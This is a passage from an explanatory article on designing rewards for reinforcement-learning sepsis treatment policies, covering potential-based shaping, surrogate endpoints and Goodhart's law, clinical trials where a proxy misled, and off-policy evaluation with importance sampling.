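The second patient's +17 only offsets the earlier penalties for her high scores, though it looks perverse because it arrives when she dies. The two returns still differ by 200. If a designer leaves out the +17 and scores the last change in SOFA like any other, the step rewards add up to the first SOFA score minus the last one. The final score is then part of the goal, and a policy can trade it against survival.

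Potential-based shaping also deals with a problem in SOFA, which can rise by 3 points when a doctor starts norepinephrine. The algorithm loses reward when the score rises but gets it back when the drug stops or, at the latest, when the stay ends, so the penalty doesn't make the best policy avoid the drug.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the best treatment in every state then has a value of 0 and all others have a negative value. Nobody knows the state values in advance, but a predicted chance of survival, p, can approximate them.

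With a final reward of ±100 and no discounting, the matching potential is 200p − 100, where p is the predicted chance of survival. If a treatment raises a patient's p from 80% to 85% and she then survives, the treatment earns 70 − 60 = 10 points and the last step earns 100 − 70 = 30. If the predictor had overestimated her chance at 95% after the treatment, the treatment would have earned 30 points and the last step only 10. The total is 40 either way, because the last step's reward offsets the predictor's error.

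Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as raising the initial Q values by Φ(s). In the earlier example of Q-learning from a single record, every estimate started at 0. Shaping with a good potential would have had the same effect as starting the estimates near the right values.

Ng and colleagues report that suitable potentials can substantially reduce learning time. In one of their experiments, described by Klassen, a program had to cross a grid on which 80% of its moves went in the intended direction. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of moves left. That program could learn by trying moves, whereas offline learning uses fixed records, and a faster algorithm only reaches the same answer sooner.

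Shaping with a potential defined on the AI Clinician's 750 states would not have changed its recommendations. Its designers computed the best policy from a table of transitions between those states, and the theorem applies to that table as it does to any other Markov decision process.

Potential-based rewards therefore add no evidence about which treatments work. They give feedback at every step, but they cannot make up for too few recorded deaths or remove confounding by indication. In the example of 2,000 patients whose severity was missing from the data, an algorithm with perfectly designed shaping rewards would still recommend treating nobody.

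### Published rewards that fail the test

The lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' reward is not potential-based, because it applies the tanh function to the change in lactate rather than to its level. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 5 mmol/L in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next three. The jump subtracts 2 × tanh(3) = 1.99 points and each fall adds 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, so the four lactate terms add up to about +2.58. Her lactate is back where it started, but her return has risen as much as it would if her chance of survival had increased by 8.6 percentage points.

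This result follows from the formula, not from observing a trained policy. A policy may not be able to control lactate well enough with fluids and vasopressors to exploit the gap. But if the lactate of a patient in the records followed this path, the estimated value of her treatment would be 2.58 points too high, and it would be too low by the same amount if her lactate rose slowly and fell quickly.

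A designer who wants to limit the influence of extreme readings can apply tanh to the level instead. For example, with Φ = −2 × tanh(lactate / 5) and no discounting, the jump from 2 to 5 subtracts 0.76 points and the three falls together add 0.76.

Penalties and bonuses for staying at a certain level also change the goal. Raghu and colleagues subtract 0.025 whenever SOFA stays the same, so a patient who remains at 8 for ten steps loses 0.25 points. Wang and colleagues subtract a tenth of the current score every two hours, so a patient whose SOFA score stays at 10 loses 12 points in a day, almost a quarter of the difference between survival and death in their reward. Roggeveen and colleagues give 3 points for each hour with good oxygen levels, which has the opposite effect because the total grows for as long as the patient stays.

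Raghu and colleagues' term for the change in SOFA is close to the right form, but it would need a zero potential at the end of the stay and a discount factor inside the difference. Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a SOFA score of 10, this is a penalty of only 0.0125 points.

A reward that fails the test can still lead to an equally good policy. Ng and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is necessary only if the designer assumes nothing more about the environment. In a particular environment, other changes can be harmless, such as an extra penalty for a treatment that was already the worst choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. But researchers don't know exactly how patients respond to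 treatment, so they can't easily rely on such exceptions.

### Predicted risk without a survival reward

Peng and colleagues used the fall in the log-odds of death as their reward. Without discounting, this has the form the theorem requires, with minus the log-odds as the potential. But the theorem only guarantees that adding such a term to an original reward leaves the goal unchanged, and they had no original reward. The return is therefore the fall in log-odds over the stay, and the goal becomes a low final predicted risk of death.

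If Peng and colleagues had set the potential to zero at the end, every policy would have had the same return, leaving the algorithm nothing to learn. If they had also added a survival reward, the same predictor would have been safe to use, because the last step would have corrected its errors. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 but did not apply it within the difference between potentials. This omission adds a small reward for each step a patient spends below a predicted risk of 50%, about 0.02 points at a risk of 10%.

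The cancellation also allows a rough check on their results. They estimate a value of 3.76 for the doctors' treatment. Apart from the small effect of discounting, this should equal the average fall in the log-odds of death over a stay. A fall that large would cut the odds of death about 43-fold, for instance lowering a risk of 50% to 2%. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range, so the estimate probably contains a lot of error.

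Rewarding survival protects patients only if survival is the right goal. If the reward should also have counted disability, shaping does not correct that omission.

### Almost the same goal, very different policies

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, wanted a more systematic source of step rewards than hand-picked scores. They trained a neural network to map each patient state to a point in a ball. Training pushed states at death to the surface and states at release towards the centre, and separated patients by which organ system was failing most. The squared distance from the centre, d, therefore measures risk on a scale from 0 (ideal health) to 1 (death). For predicting death within 24 hours, d had an AUROC of 0.83, versus 0.72 for SOFA.

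Nanayakkara and colleagues set the final reward at −15 for death and 15 × (1 − d) for survival. The reward is 13.5 for a survivor who leaves intensive care with a d of 0.1 and 9 for one who leaves with 0.4. They made the survival reward depend on d because some survivors of sepsis remain at high risk, so the goal is to survive in good condition, as far as d measures it.

They tried two step rewards, with hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.999:

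r₁ = 0.375 × [d(s) − d(s′)]

r₂ = 3.75 × [d(s) − d(s′)] − 0.25 × d(s′), where the second term applies only if d(s′) is above 0.5

The first is almost exactly a difference of potentials. Even if the potential isn't zero at the end of a stay, the undiscounted total over the stay can't exceed 0.375 points in either direction, which is tiny compared with a final reward of 15.

The second reward can change the goal because its penalty accumulates every hour. Suppose a patient spends seven days at a d of 0.8, then recovers and leaves intensive care with a d of 0.3. Her return is roughly −20, whereas it would have been about −16 if she had died in the first hour. The formula therefore gives an immediate death a higher return than a slow recovery. Patients may rarely spend a week at such high risk, but the choice of treatment matters most for those who do.

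Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the treatments the resulting policies recommended. The table's last row comes from Nanayakkara's separate work on survival values, which replace the discount factor with the estimated chance of surviving each hour. The percentages are shares of all patient states.

| Policy | No treatment | Fluids only | Any vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 28% | 55% | 17% |
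| Final reward only | 65% | 28% | 6% |
| Final reward and r₁ | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| Final reward and r₂ | 32% | 58% | 9% |
| Survival values | 60% | 22% | 18% |

The best policy under r₁ should be nearly the same as the best policy under the final reward alone, but the learned policies recommend vasopressors in 43% and 6% of states. If the comparison policy used a plain +15 for every survivor, the different final reward could explain part of the gap. The rest is probably estimation error, since the step rewards barely change the goal. The theorem applies to the exact best policy, and a neural network trained on about 18,000 patients, only a tenth of whom died, can end up far from it.

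Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that the policy trained with r₂ recommends few vasopressors because doctors usually give them to high-risk patients, so the records contain few such patients who didn't receive them. The algorithm has to guess what would have happened to these patients without the drugs, which is one source of error.

The survival values are meant to maximise the chance of leaving intensive care alive, but both studies exclude patients who died in hospital afterwards. This keeps those deaths from counting as successes, but it also means the algorithms can't learn to prevent them.

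Among patients who died, the survival-value policy unexpectedly resembled the doctors in using vasopressors less often as death approached, while the policy trained on a final reward alone used them more often. The doctors' pattern may reflect families' decisions to stop treatment, but the policy had no information about those decisions, and Nanayakkara does not explain the resemblance. Neither study claims that its policies are better than the doctors' treatment.

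### Using step rewards only to rule treatments out

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) use SOFA and lactate only to remove treatments that look poor. Their method then chooses among the rest with a survival reward alone. They reason that a measurement too noisy to identify the best treatment may still be good enough to identify bad ones.

In the first stage, the algorithm learns a vector for each treatment, with one value per reward. For sepsis there are five rewards: +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days or −100 if not, and the falls in SOFA and in lactate, each measured over one step and over two. Any weights that add up to 1 can combine the five values into a single score. An invented example with three values shows how these scores rule out treatments.

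| Treatment | Survival value | SOFA value | Lactate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |

Treatment C is worse than A on all three measures, so no weighting can make it the best choice and the algorithm removes it. B stays because it scores higher than A if SOFA and lactate have enough weight. The second stage considers only survival, so the algorithm chooses A.

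Learning the vector is harder than learning one value, because the ordinary update needs the best treatment in the next state, which depends on the weights. At each update, Shirali and colleagues draw a random weighting, use it to pick the next treatment, and update the whole vector from that treatment's values. They favour weightings that would have made the recorded treatment a likely choice. The chosen next treatment may not be the best under other weightings, so the estimates tend to be too low. For patient records, they also penalise high values for treatments absent from the data.

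The removal step is approximate too. In each state, the algorithm draws at least three weightings per available treatment, which comes to at least 75 in total for sepsis. For each weighting, it picks one treatment at random, with better-scoring treatments more likely to be picked. It keeps every treatment picked at least once and removes the rest. A setting called β controls how strongly the picks favour high scores, and a higher β removes more treatments. Because the picks are random, a treatment with a 2% chance of being picked each time still has a 22% chance of being removed after 75 picks.

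The second stage is ordinary Q-learning on the survival reward, except that the maximum in the update covers only the remaining treatments.

### What pruning achieved

Shirali and colleagues first tested the method on a game in which a program lands a spacecraft, and on a simple sepsis simulator where the treatments were antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Simulated patients went home when their vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and died if three or more signs were abnormal. To mimic how scarce outcomes are in real records, the team hid the final reward for 90% of the simulated patients.

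In both tests, pruning led to higher returns than training on the sparse reward alone, at every pruning strength the team tried. Ordinary Q-learning with step rewards added directly did about as well when the weights happened to be right. But when the team raised the weight of the step rewards in the sepsis simulator from 0.1 to 1, Q-learning's return fell from 2 to −8, which was worse than using no step rewards. The pruned policies changed little under different assumptions about the weights. This is good evidence that pruning reduces the damage from a badly chosen weight, at least when the algorithm can collect new experience from a simulator.

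The test on patient records used the usual 25 treatments and 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, 4,917 of which ended in death within 90 days. The table shows off-policy estimates with standard errors from ten training runs. For the two methods without pruning, it shows the best of three settings.

| Policy | Estimated value | Treatments left per state | Doctor's treatment still available |
|---|---|---|---|
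| Doctors | 51.9 | – | – |
| Penalty on unrecorded treatments, no pruning | 35 ± 21 | 25 | 100% |
| Only treatments doctors often chose | 51 ± 22 | not given | not given |
| Light pruning (β = 20) | 32 ± 12 | 19.7 | 95% |
| Moderate pruning (β = 40) | 41 ± 15 | 11.6 | 83% |
| Strict pruning (β = 160) | 66 ± 19 | 4.1 | 49% |

Strict pruning has the highest estimate, at 66, compared with 51.9 for the doctors. On the undiscounted scale, these values correspond to 83% and 76% survival. But the difference of about 14 points is smaller than the standard error of 19, so the result is compatible with no improvement over the doctors. The two milder versions scored below the doctors. Pruning also made no clear difference to how well the learned values separated patients who died from those who survived.

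The pruned lists mostly exclude extreme doses and combinations such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid, which Shirali and colleagues take as a sign that the lists are clinically sensible. The lists also retain the doctors' choices far more often than random lists of the same length would. Even so, strict pruning removed the treatment the doctor had given about half the time. Some of those treatments may have been mistakes, but others may have been based on information missing from the records.

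Unlike potential-based shaping, pruning does not guarantee that the best treatment for survival remains available. In the simulator experiments, the random weightings gave survival an average weight of 1/41 and each step reward ten times that. Shirali and colleagues describe their settings for patient records as largely similar. If they used the same weightings there, a death counted on average as much as a lasting rise of about 7 SOFA points. In Raghu and colleagues' reward, it counted as much as a lasting rise of 240 points. Pruning could then remove a treatment that saves lives but leaves SOFA higher when the record ends, as norepinephrine does in a patient who still needs it.

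## How a proxy outcome can improve while more patients die

SOFA, lactate and blood pressure are **proxy outcomes**, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. Clinical researchers call them surrogate endpoints and, like designers of step rewards, use them because waiting for deaths is slow. Cancer trials that measure overall survival need many patients and long follow-up, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, so researchers have looked for three decades for earlier measurements to replace overall survival.

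A proxy that predicts death is useful only if improving it also helps patients survive. Patients with low blood pressure die more often, perhaps because low pressure deprives their organs of oxygen or because the worst infections cause both the low pressure and the deaths. A drug that raises blood pressure should save lives in the first case, but in the second it may change only the measurement. Past records can show the same association in either case.

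### A drug that reaches its target

Suppose 60% of patients reach their target blood pressure without a new drug, and 90% reach it with the drug. In past records, 20% of patients at target died, as did 40% of those below it. Without the drug, 28% of patients die (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40%). A designer who assumes that the drug won't change these two death rates expects 22% to die with it (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%).

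The table compares this forecast with two other possibilities, for 100 patients.

| | At target | Deaths at target | Below target | Deaths below target | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60 | 12 (20%) | 40 | 16 (40%) | 28 |
| Drug, if pressure determines survival | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 22 |
| Drug, if pressure only reflects illness | 90 | 24 (27%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 28 |
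| Drug, if pressure determines survival but the drug is toxic | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 5 (50%) | 32 |

If blood pressure only reflects illness, the 30 patients whom the drug brings up to target keep their 40% risk of death, so the drug saves nobody. In the toxic case, raising blood pressure does help, but the drug also adds 10 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, for instance by damaging the heart. This outweighs the average reduction of 6 points from higher blood pressure, so 32 patients die instead of 28.

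A reward of 1 for each patient at target averages 0.6 without the drug and 0.9 with it in all of these cases, so the algorithm always chooses the drug. More records or a better learning method would not help, because the algorithm has estimated its reward correctly.

To find the harm, researchers have to compare deaths between treated and untreated patients, because looking at treated patients alone would not reveal it either. When the drug is toxic, 30% of treated patients at the blood pressure target die, compared with 50% of those below it, so blood pressure still predicts survival as well as before.

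### What a valid surrogate would have to do

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods, gives his definition: a test of whether treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to relapses in multiple sclerosis:

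1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

Prentice wrote the last condition in terms of the death rate λ at time t:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here S is the surrogate's value up to that time and Z is the treatment group. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment she got should not change their estimate of her risk. In the blood-pressure example, this holds only if pressure determines survival and the drug is not toxic. Then 20% of patients at target die with or without the drug. With the drug, 27% of patients at target die if pressure only reflects illness, and 30% die if the drug is toxic.

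*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Most drugs act on the body in several ways, and a single effect on survival that bypasses the surrogate violates the requirement. A surrogate that meets it for one drug can fail it for another with different side effects. This is a serious obstacle for reward design because a sepsis policy typically chooses among 25 treatments.

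The condition is also hard to test, because researchers have to show that no effect remains, and a small trial may miss a remaining effect. If the drug's toxicity added 2 percentage points to the risk of death instead of 10, a trial would need about 6,500 patients at target in each group to detect the difference between 20% and 22% mortality.

A trial has to show that the treatment changes survival before researchers can test whether the surrogate accounts for the change. This is a problem in sepsis, because none of the seven large trials that Mebazaa and colleagues list improved short-term survival. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

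The same guideline describes a newer approach, **principal stratification**, which compares what would happen to the same patients with and without treatment. One requirement is that a treatment can affect the true outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. The toxic drug fails this requirement because 60 of the 100 patients would have reached their target anyway, yet the drug raises their risk of death from 20% to 30%. But no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers need further assumptions to work out who those 60 are.

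### Four trials in which proxy and survival disagreed

Randomised trials have found treatments that, like the toxic drug, improved a proxy while more patients died, and one treatment with the opposite pattern. These trials are well known partly because their results surprised doctors, so they show that proxies can mislead, but not how often.

| Treatment tested | Patients | Effect on the proxy | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths in the comparison group |
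|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide after a heart attack | 1,498 | Fewer extra heartbeats | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| 546C88 in septic shock | 797 | Target blood pressure with less of other vasopressors | 59% | 49% |
| Tight glucose control in intensive care | 6,104 | Average glucose of 115 mg/dL instead of 144 | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Smaller breaths on a ventilator | 861 | Worse oxygenation at first | 31.0% | 39.8% |

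The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra beats from the heart's lower chambers would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and the trial randomised only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress. The proxy had therefore already improved in every randomised patient before the comparison with placebo began.

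The final report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 755 patients on either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Yet the groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal events, so adding all of these to the reward would still not have revealed the harm.

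Nitric oxide widens blood vessels, and the drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes it. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor N G-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)* (Watson, Grover and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of 312 patients with septic shock in which doctors adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure at 70 mmHg. They kept it there, and the patients on 546C88 needed less of the conventional vasopressors. But their hearts pumped less blood and delivered less oxygen to the body.

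Blood pressure can hold steady while blood flow falls, because pressure is roughly flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If resistance rises by 25% and flow falls by 20%, the pressure stays the same. The original SOFA score would have made the drug 546C88 look even better, because it counts norepinephrine but not 546C88.

In the larger survival trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004), doctors in 124 intensive-care units aimed for a blood pressure of 70 to 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. The trial stopped early after a safety review. By day 28, 259 of 439 patients on 546C88 had died, compared with 174 of 358 on placebo, and a larger share of the deaths in the 546C88 group had cardiovascular causes. This is stronger evidence against rewarding blood pressure than the SEPSISPAM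 trial. It shows that reaching a pressure target is not enough to establish that a drug helps, though it does not show that norepinephrine has the same effect as 546C88.

**Blood glucose.** High glucose is associated with worse outcomes in acutely ill patients, and after an encouraging early study many professional organisations recommended lowering it to normal. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested this in 42 hospitals. The target was 81 to 108 mg/dL in one group and 180 or less in the other. A computerised algorithm guided the insulin doses in both groups, which makes this trial the closest of the four to a learned dosing policy.

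Tight control increased deaths within 90 days by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.8), or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia, a glucose level of 40 mg/dL or less, affected 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others. Hypoglycaemia may not explain the extra deaths. Finfer and colleagues suggest that insulin might also harm the heart and circulation, but they did not design the trial to test this.

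Many of the alternatives to a 90-day survival reward would have shown little sign of the harm. The groups had similar numbers of new organ failures and spent similar times on ventilators and in intensive care. Death rates at day 28 differed by only 1.5 percentage points (22.3% against 20.8%), which could have been chance. This doesn't settle whether designers should count deaths at 28 or 90 days, but it shows that an earlier cutoff can miss harm.

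**Oxygenation.** Doctors used to ventilate patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury, using breaths of 10 to 15 mL per kilogram of body weight. Breaths this large can injure the lungs by stretching them. The ARDS Network compared 12 mL/kg with 6 mL/kg in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), and stopped the trial after 861 patients because fewer patients were dying with the smaller breaths.

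Patients on smaller breaths had worse oxygenation early on, so a step reward for oxygen levels, like the one Roggeveen and colleagues used, would at first have favoured larger breaths. An algorithm following this proxy would have rejected a treatment that prevented almost nine deaths per 100 patients. Time off the ventilator, also measured in the trial, correctly favoured smaller breaths. Patients on smaller breaths averaged 12 of the first 28 days without a ventilator, compared with 10 for the others.

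### Four ways to lose the connection

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it distinguishes four kinds.

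**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If a proxy equals the true goal plus random error, choosing the option with the highest proxy value also favors options whose error happens to be high. Suppose a designer uses the average fall in lactate to predict how much each of 25 treatments changes survival, with only a dozen patients per treatment. The true effects and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the treatment that looks best will then appear about 11 points better than the mean treatment, but only half of that difference will be real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, since a designer who knows the size of the errors can shrink the estimates accordingly.

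**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its relationship with the goal is different. Glucose is a plausible example. Lower may be better between 300 and 150 mg/dL, but a level of 40 is dangerous, and a straight line fitted to patients in the ordinary range would miss this change. Hypoglycaemia could fit either of the two forms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, a modelled relationship that was too simple from the start or a relationship that changes beyond a threshold.

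**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. Heart damage may cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. This could explain why the drugs in CAST failed to save lives, but not why they more than doubled the death rate. The drugs must also have done harm in another way, which the investigators did not know.

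**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the proxy. If a health service paid intensive-care units for a low average lactate, staff could stop testing the patients they expected to have high values. A dosing policy can't do this, because its only actions are doses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, uses the same term for a policy that manipulates its proxy, but a policy can do so only if it has actions that affect the measurement.

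The toxic drug in the blood-pressure example does not fit neatly into this scheme. Pressure still predicts survival among treated patients, and raising it still helps them. It is a poor guide to survival only when the designer uses it to compare the drug with no drug. This kind of side effect may be the most important failure for reward design, because it can occur without noise, extreme values or anyone gaming the measurement.

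### Is an algorithm worse than a clinician with the same target?

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more when the proxy is optimised more strongly. It seems to follow that an algorithm trained to maximise a measurement will do more harm than a clinician who watches it. The clinician also sees the patient and can ignore the target if something looks wrong.

Finfer and colleagues report that some clinicians rarely used tight glucose control, even though professional organisations recommended it, partly because they worried about hypoglycaemia. During the NICE-SUGAR trial, doctors withdrew 115 patients from tight control and 48 from conventional control. A policy rewarded only for keeping glucose in the target range would have earned no extra reward for making such exceptions.

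But clinicians made the treatment decisions in all of these trials, and patients still died because of the treatments. Doctors gave 546C88 until blood pressure reached the target, as an algorithm rewarded for reaching that target would have done. When the only choice is between a drug and no drug, any clinician or algorithm that relies on the proxy will make the same mistake.

An algorithm differs from a clinician mainly in how many options it compares, and comparing more isn't always worse. In the lactate example, suppose a clinician considers only three of the 25 treatments. The apparent best will look 4.8 points better than average but really be 2.4 points better. An algorithm that compares all 25 will overestimate the benefit of its choice by more (5.6 points instead of 2.4), but the true benefit will also be more than twice as large.

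This result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Suppose each treatment has a 4% chance of being one that greatly improves the proxy but kills patients. The chance of finding at least one such treatment is 11.5% when comparing three treatments and 64% when comparing 25. Anyone who judges by the proxy alone will choose such a treatment if they find one, so comparing more treatments is much more dangerous here.

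Sepsis policies choose among doses of treatments that doctors already use, and designers often forbid rare doses. This makes unexpected toxicity less likely, but familiar treatments can also be harmful. Breaths of 12 mL/kg, for example, were standard practice before the ARDS Network trial. A policy restricted to common settings at that time and rewarded for early oxygenation could well have recommended them, because they were common and improved early oxygenation.

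An algorithm is therefore more dangerous than a clinician when it can choose treatments that improve the proxy but do serious harm, and when its reward doesn't reflect that harm and its supervisors can't detect it. Otherwise it may do better, because it can compare more treatments than a clinician has time to consider.

### Using proxies anyway

Designers can't avoid proxies, so they have to decide which ones to trust and how much weight to give them. Even survival at 90 days is a proxy for a longer life in acceptable health, and measuring that full outcome would delay the reward until years after the treatment decisions.

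Some surrogates do pass Prentice's test. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* analysed one randomised cancer trial and found that survival without disease progression at two and three years met the criteria as a surrogate for survival at five years. After adjustment for the surrogate, treatment had no significant remaining effect. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a non-significant result can't rule out a small effect, and anyone who died in the first two or three years counted as a bad result on both measures. A surrogate that includes death is safer because deaths count against it, but it is less like lactate or blood pressure.

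Combining a proxy with a survival reward makes the algorithm less likely to choose a harmful treatment. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the toxic drug has an expected return of 36, compared with 44 without it, so the algorithm rejects it. Adding a bonus for reaching the target blood pressure raises the drug's expected return by 0.3 times the bonus relative to not using it. The algorithm will therefore choose the drug only if the bonus is above about 27 points. A designer who doesn't know how toxic the drug is can't calculate this limit, but a small bonus is safer than a large one. Potential-based shaping avoids the trade-off.

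To justify a large weight on a proxy, researchers would need several randomised trials of the treatments the policy can choose. For each trial, they could compare the treatment's effect on the proxy with its effect on deaths. If trials of fluids and vasopressors consistently found that larger falls in lactate went with larger falls in mortality, that would support a lactate reward much more strongly than the correlation between lactate and death in individual patients does.

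## Judging a learned policy from past records

Such trials take years, so designers usually rely on off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends.

### How the weights work

The estimated value of a policy π is a weighted average of the patients' returns:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

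G₁ is the first patient's return and w₁ is her weight, which is a product with one factor for each time step:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment in that state, and b(a|s) is the probability that doctors would choose it, estimated from the records. If doctors gave a treatment to one in five patients in some state and the policy always gives it, each patient who got it has a factor of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and so counts as five patients.

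The 2,000 invented patients from the example of confounding by indication provide a simple test because each faces only one decision. Treating nobody would lead to 600 deaths, or 30%. To evaluate that policy, the method gives treated patients a weight of zero, so it uses only the 1,100 untreated ones.

| Untreated patients | Deaths | Weight if the records include severity | Weight if they don't |
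|---|---|---|---|
| 200 severe | 100 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 1 / 0.55 = 1.82 |
| 900 mild | 90 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.55 = 1.82 |
| Estimated mortality | | 30% | 17% |

If the records include severity, each of the few untreated severe patients counts five times and the estimate is exactly right. If they don't, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the policy looks much safer than it is. The weights can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

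### Why long stays defeat the method

If a policy allows only one sepsis treatment in each state, a patient's record gets zero weight in the estimate as soon as her doctors choose a different treatment. If doctors choose the policy's treatment half the time, independently at each step, the chance that they match it throughout an 18-step stay is (1/2)¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. The AI Clinician's training database had only 17,083 admissions. At 90% agreement, 15% of 18-step stays would match. Short stays match far more often, with a 1 in 16 chance for a four-step stay at 50% agreement, so they dominate the estimate.

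A single match wouldn't help much. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients, so if one of 17,083 patients matched with a weight of 262,144 and survived, the estimate would be 262,144 × 100 / 17,083, or about 1,535, on a scale that ends at 100. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the possible range, but it would still be exactly +100 or −100, depending on whether that one patient lived.

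The **effective sample size** is the number of equally weighted patients who would give a similarly precise estimate. The usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one patient has a weight of 100 and 999 others have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4. Some researchers instead count the patients with nonzero weights, which gives an upper limit on the effective sample size.

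In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) evaluated a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

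With 25 equally weighted patients and the cohort's mortality of 21%, the 95% margin of error is about ±32 points on the scale from −100 to +100, or ±16 percentage points of survival. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage over doctors was 27.6 points, although that estimate came from a test database about 20 times larger.

The choice of estimator also changed the result. A **doubly robust** estimator starts from a model's predicted returns and uses the weights to correct the model's errors. The learned policy looked better than the doctors under this estimator. Under a form of weighted importance sampling without such a model, it showed no clear advantage, and a policy of never treating anyone scored highest. The model on its own put the learned policy's return at about 70, although saving every patient would give only about 51 for stays of average length at the discount factor of 0.95 that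 Gottesman and colleagues used.

They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), a University of Michigan study, evaluates such a policy for drugs that remove excess fluid. The policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day for at most eight days, with the same final reward of ±100 as the AI Clinician. It leaves the decision to doctors in 36 of 60 states, recommends their usual choice in 22 and differs from that choice in only two.

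The Michigan team tested the policy on 6,805 later admissions. As a check, they estimated mortality under the doctors' own treatment at 6.2%, which matched the actual figure. For admissions in which the policy meaningfully differed from doctors, they estimated that following the policy would lower mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This claim is more modest than the AI Clinician's and easier to believe, though doctors may still have known something about those patients that the records didn't include.

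### The dispute over the AI Clinician

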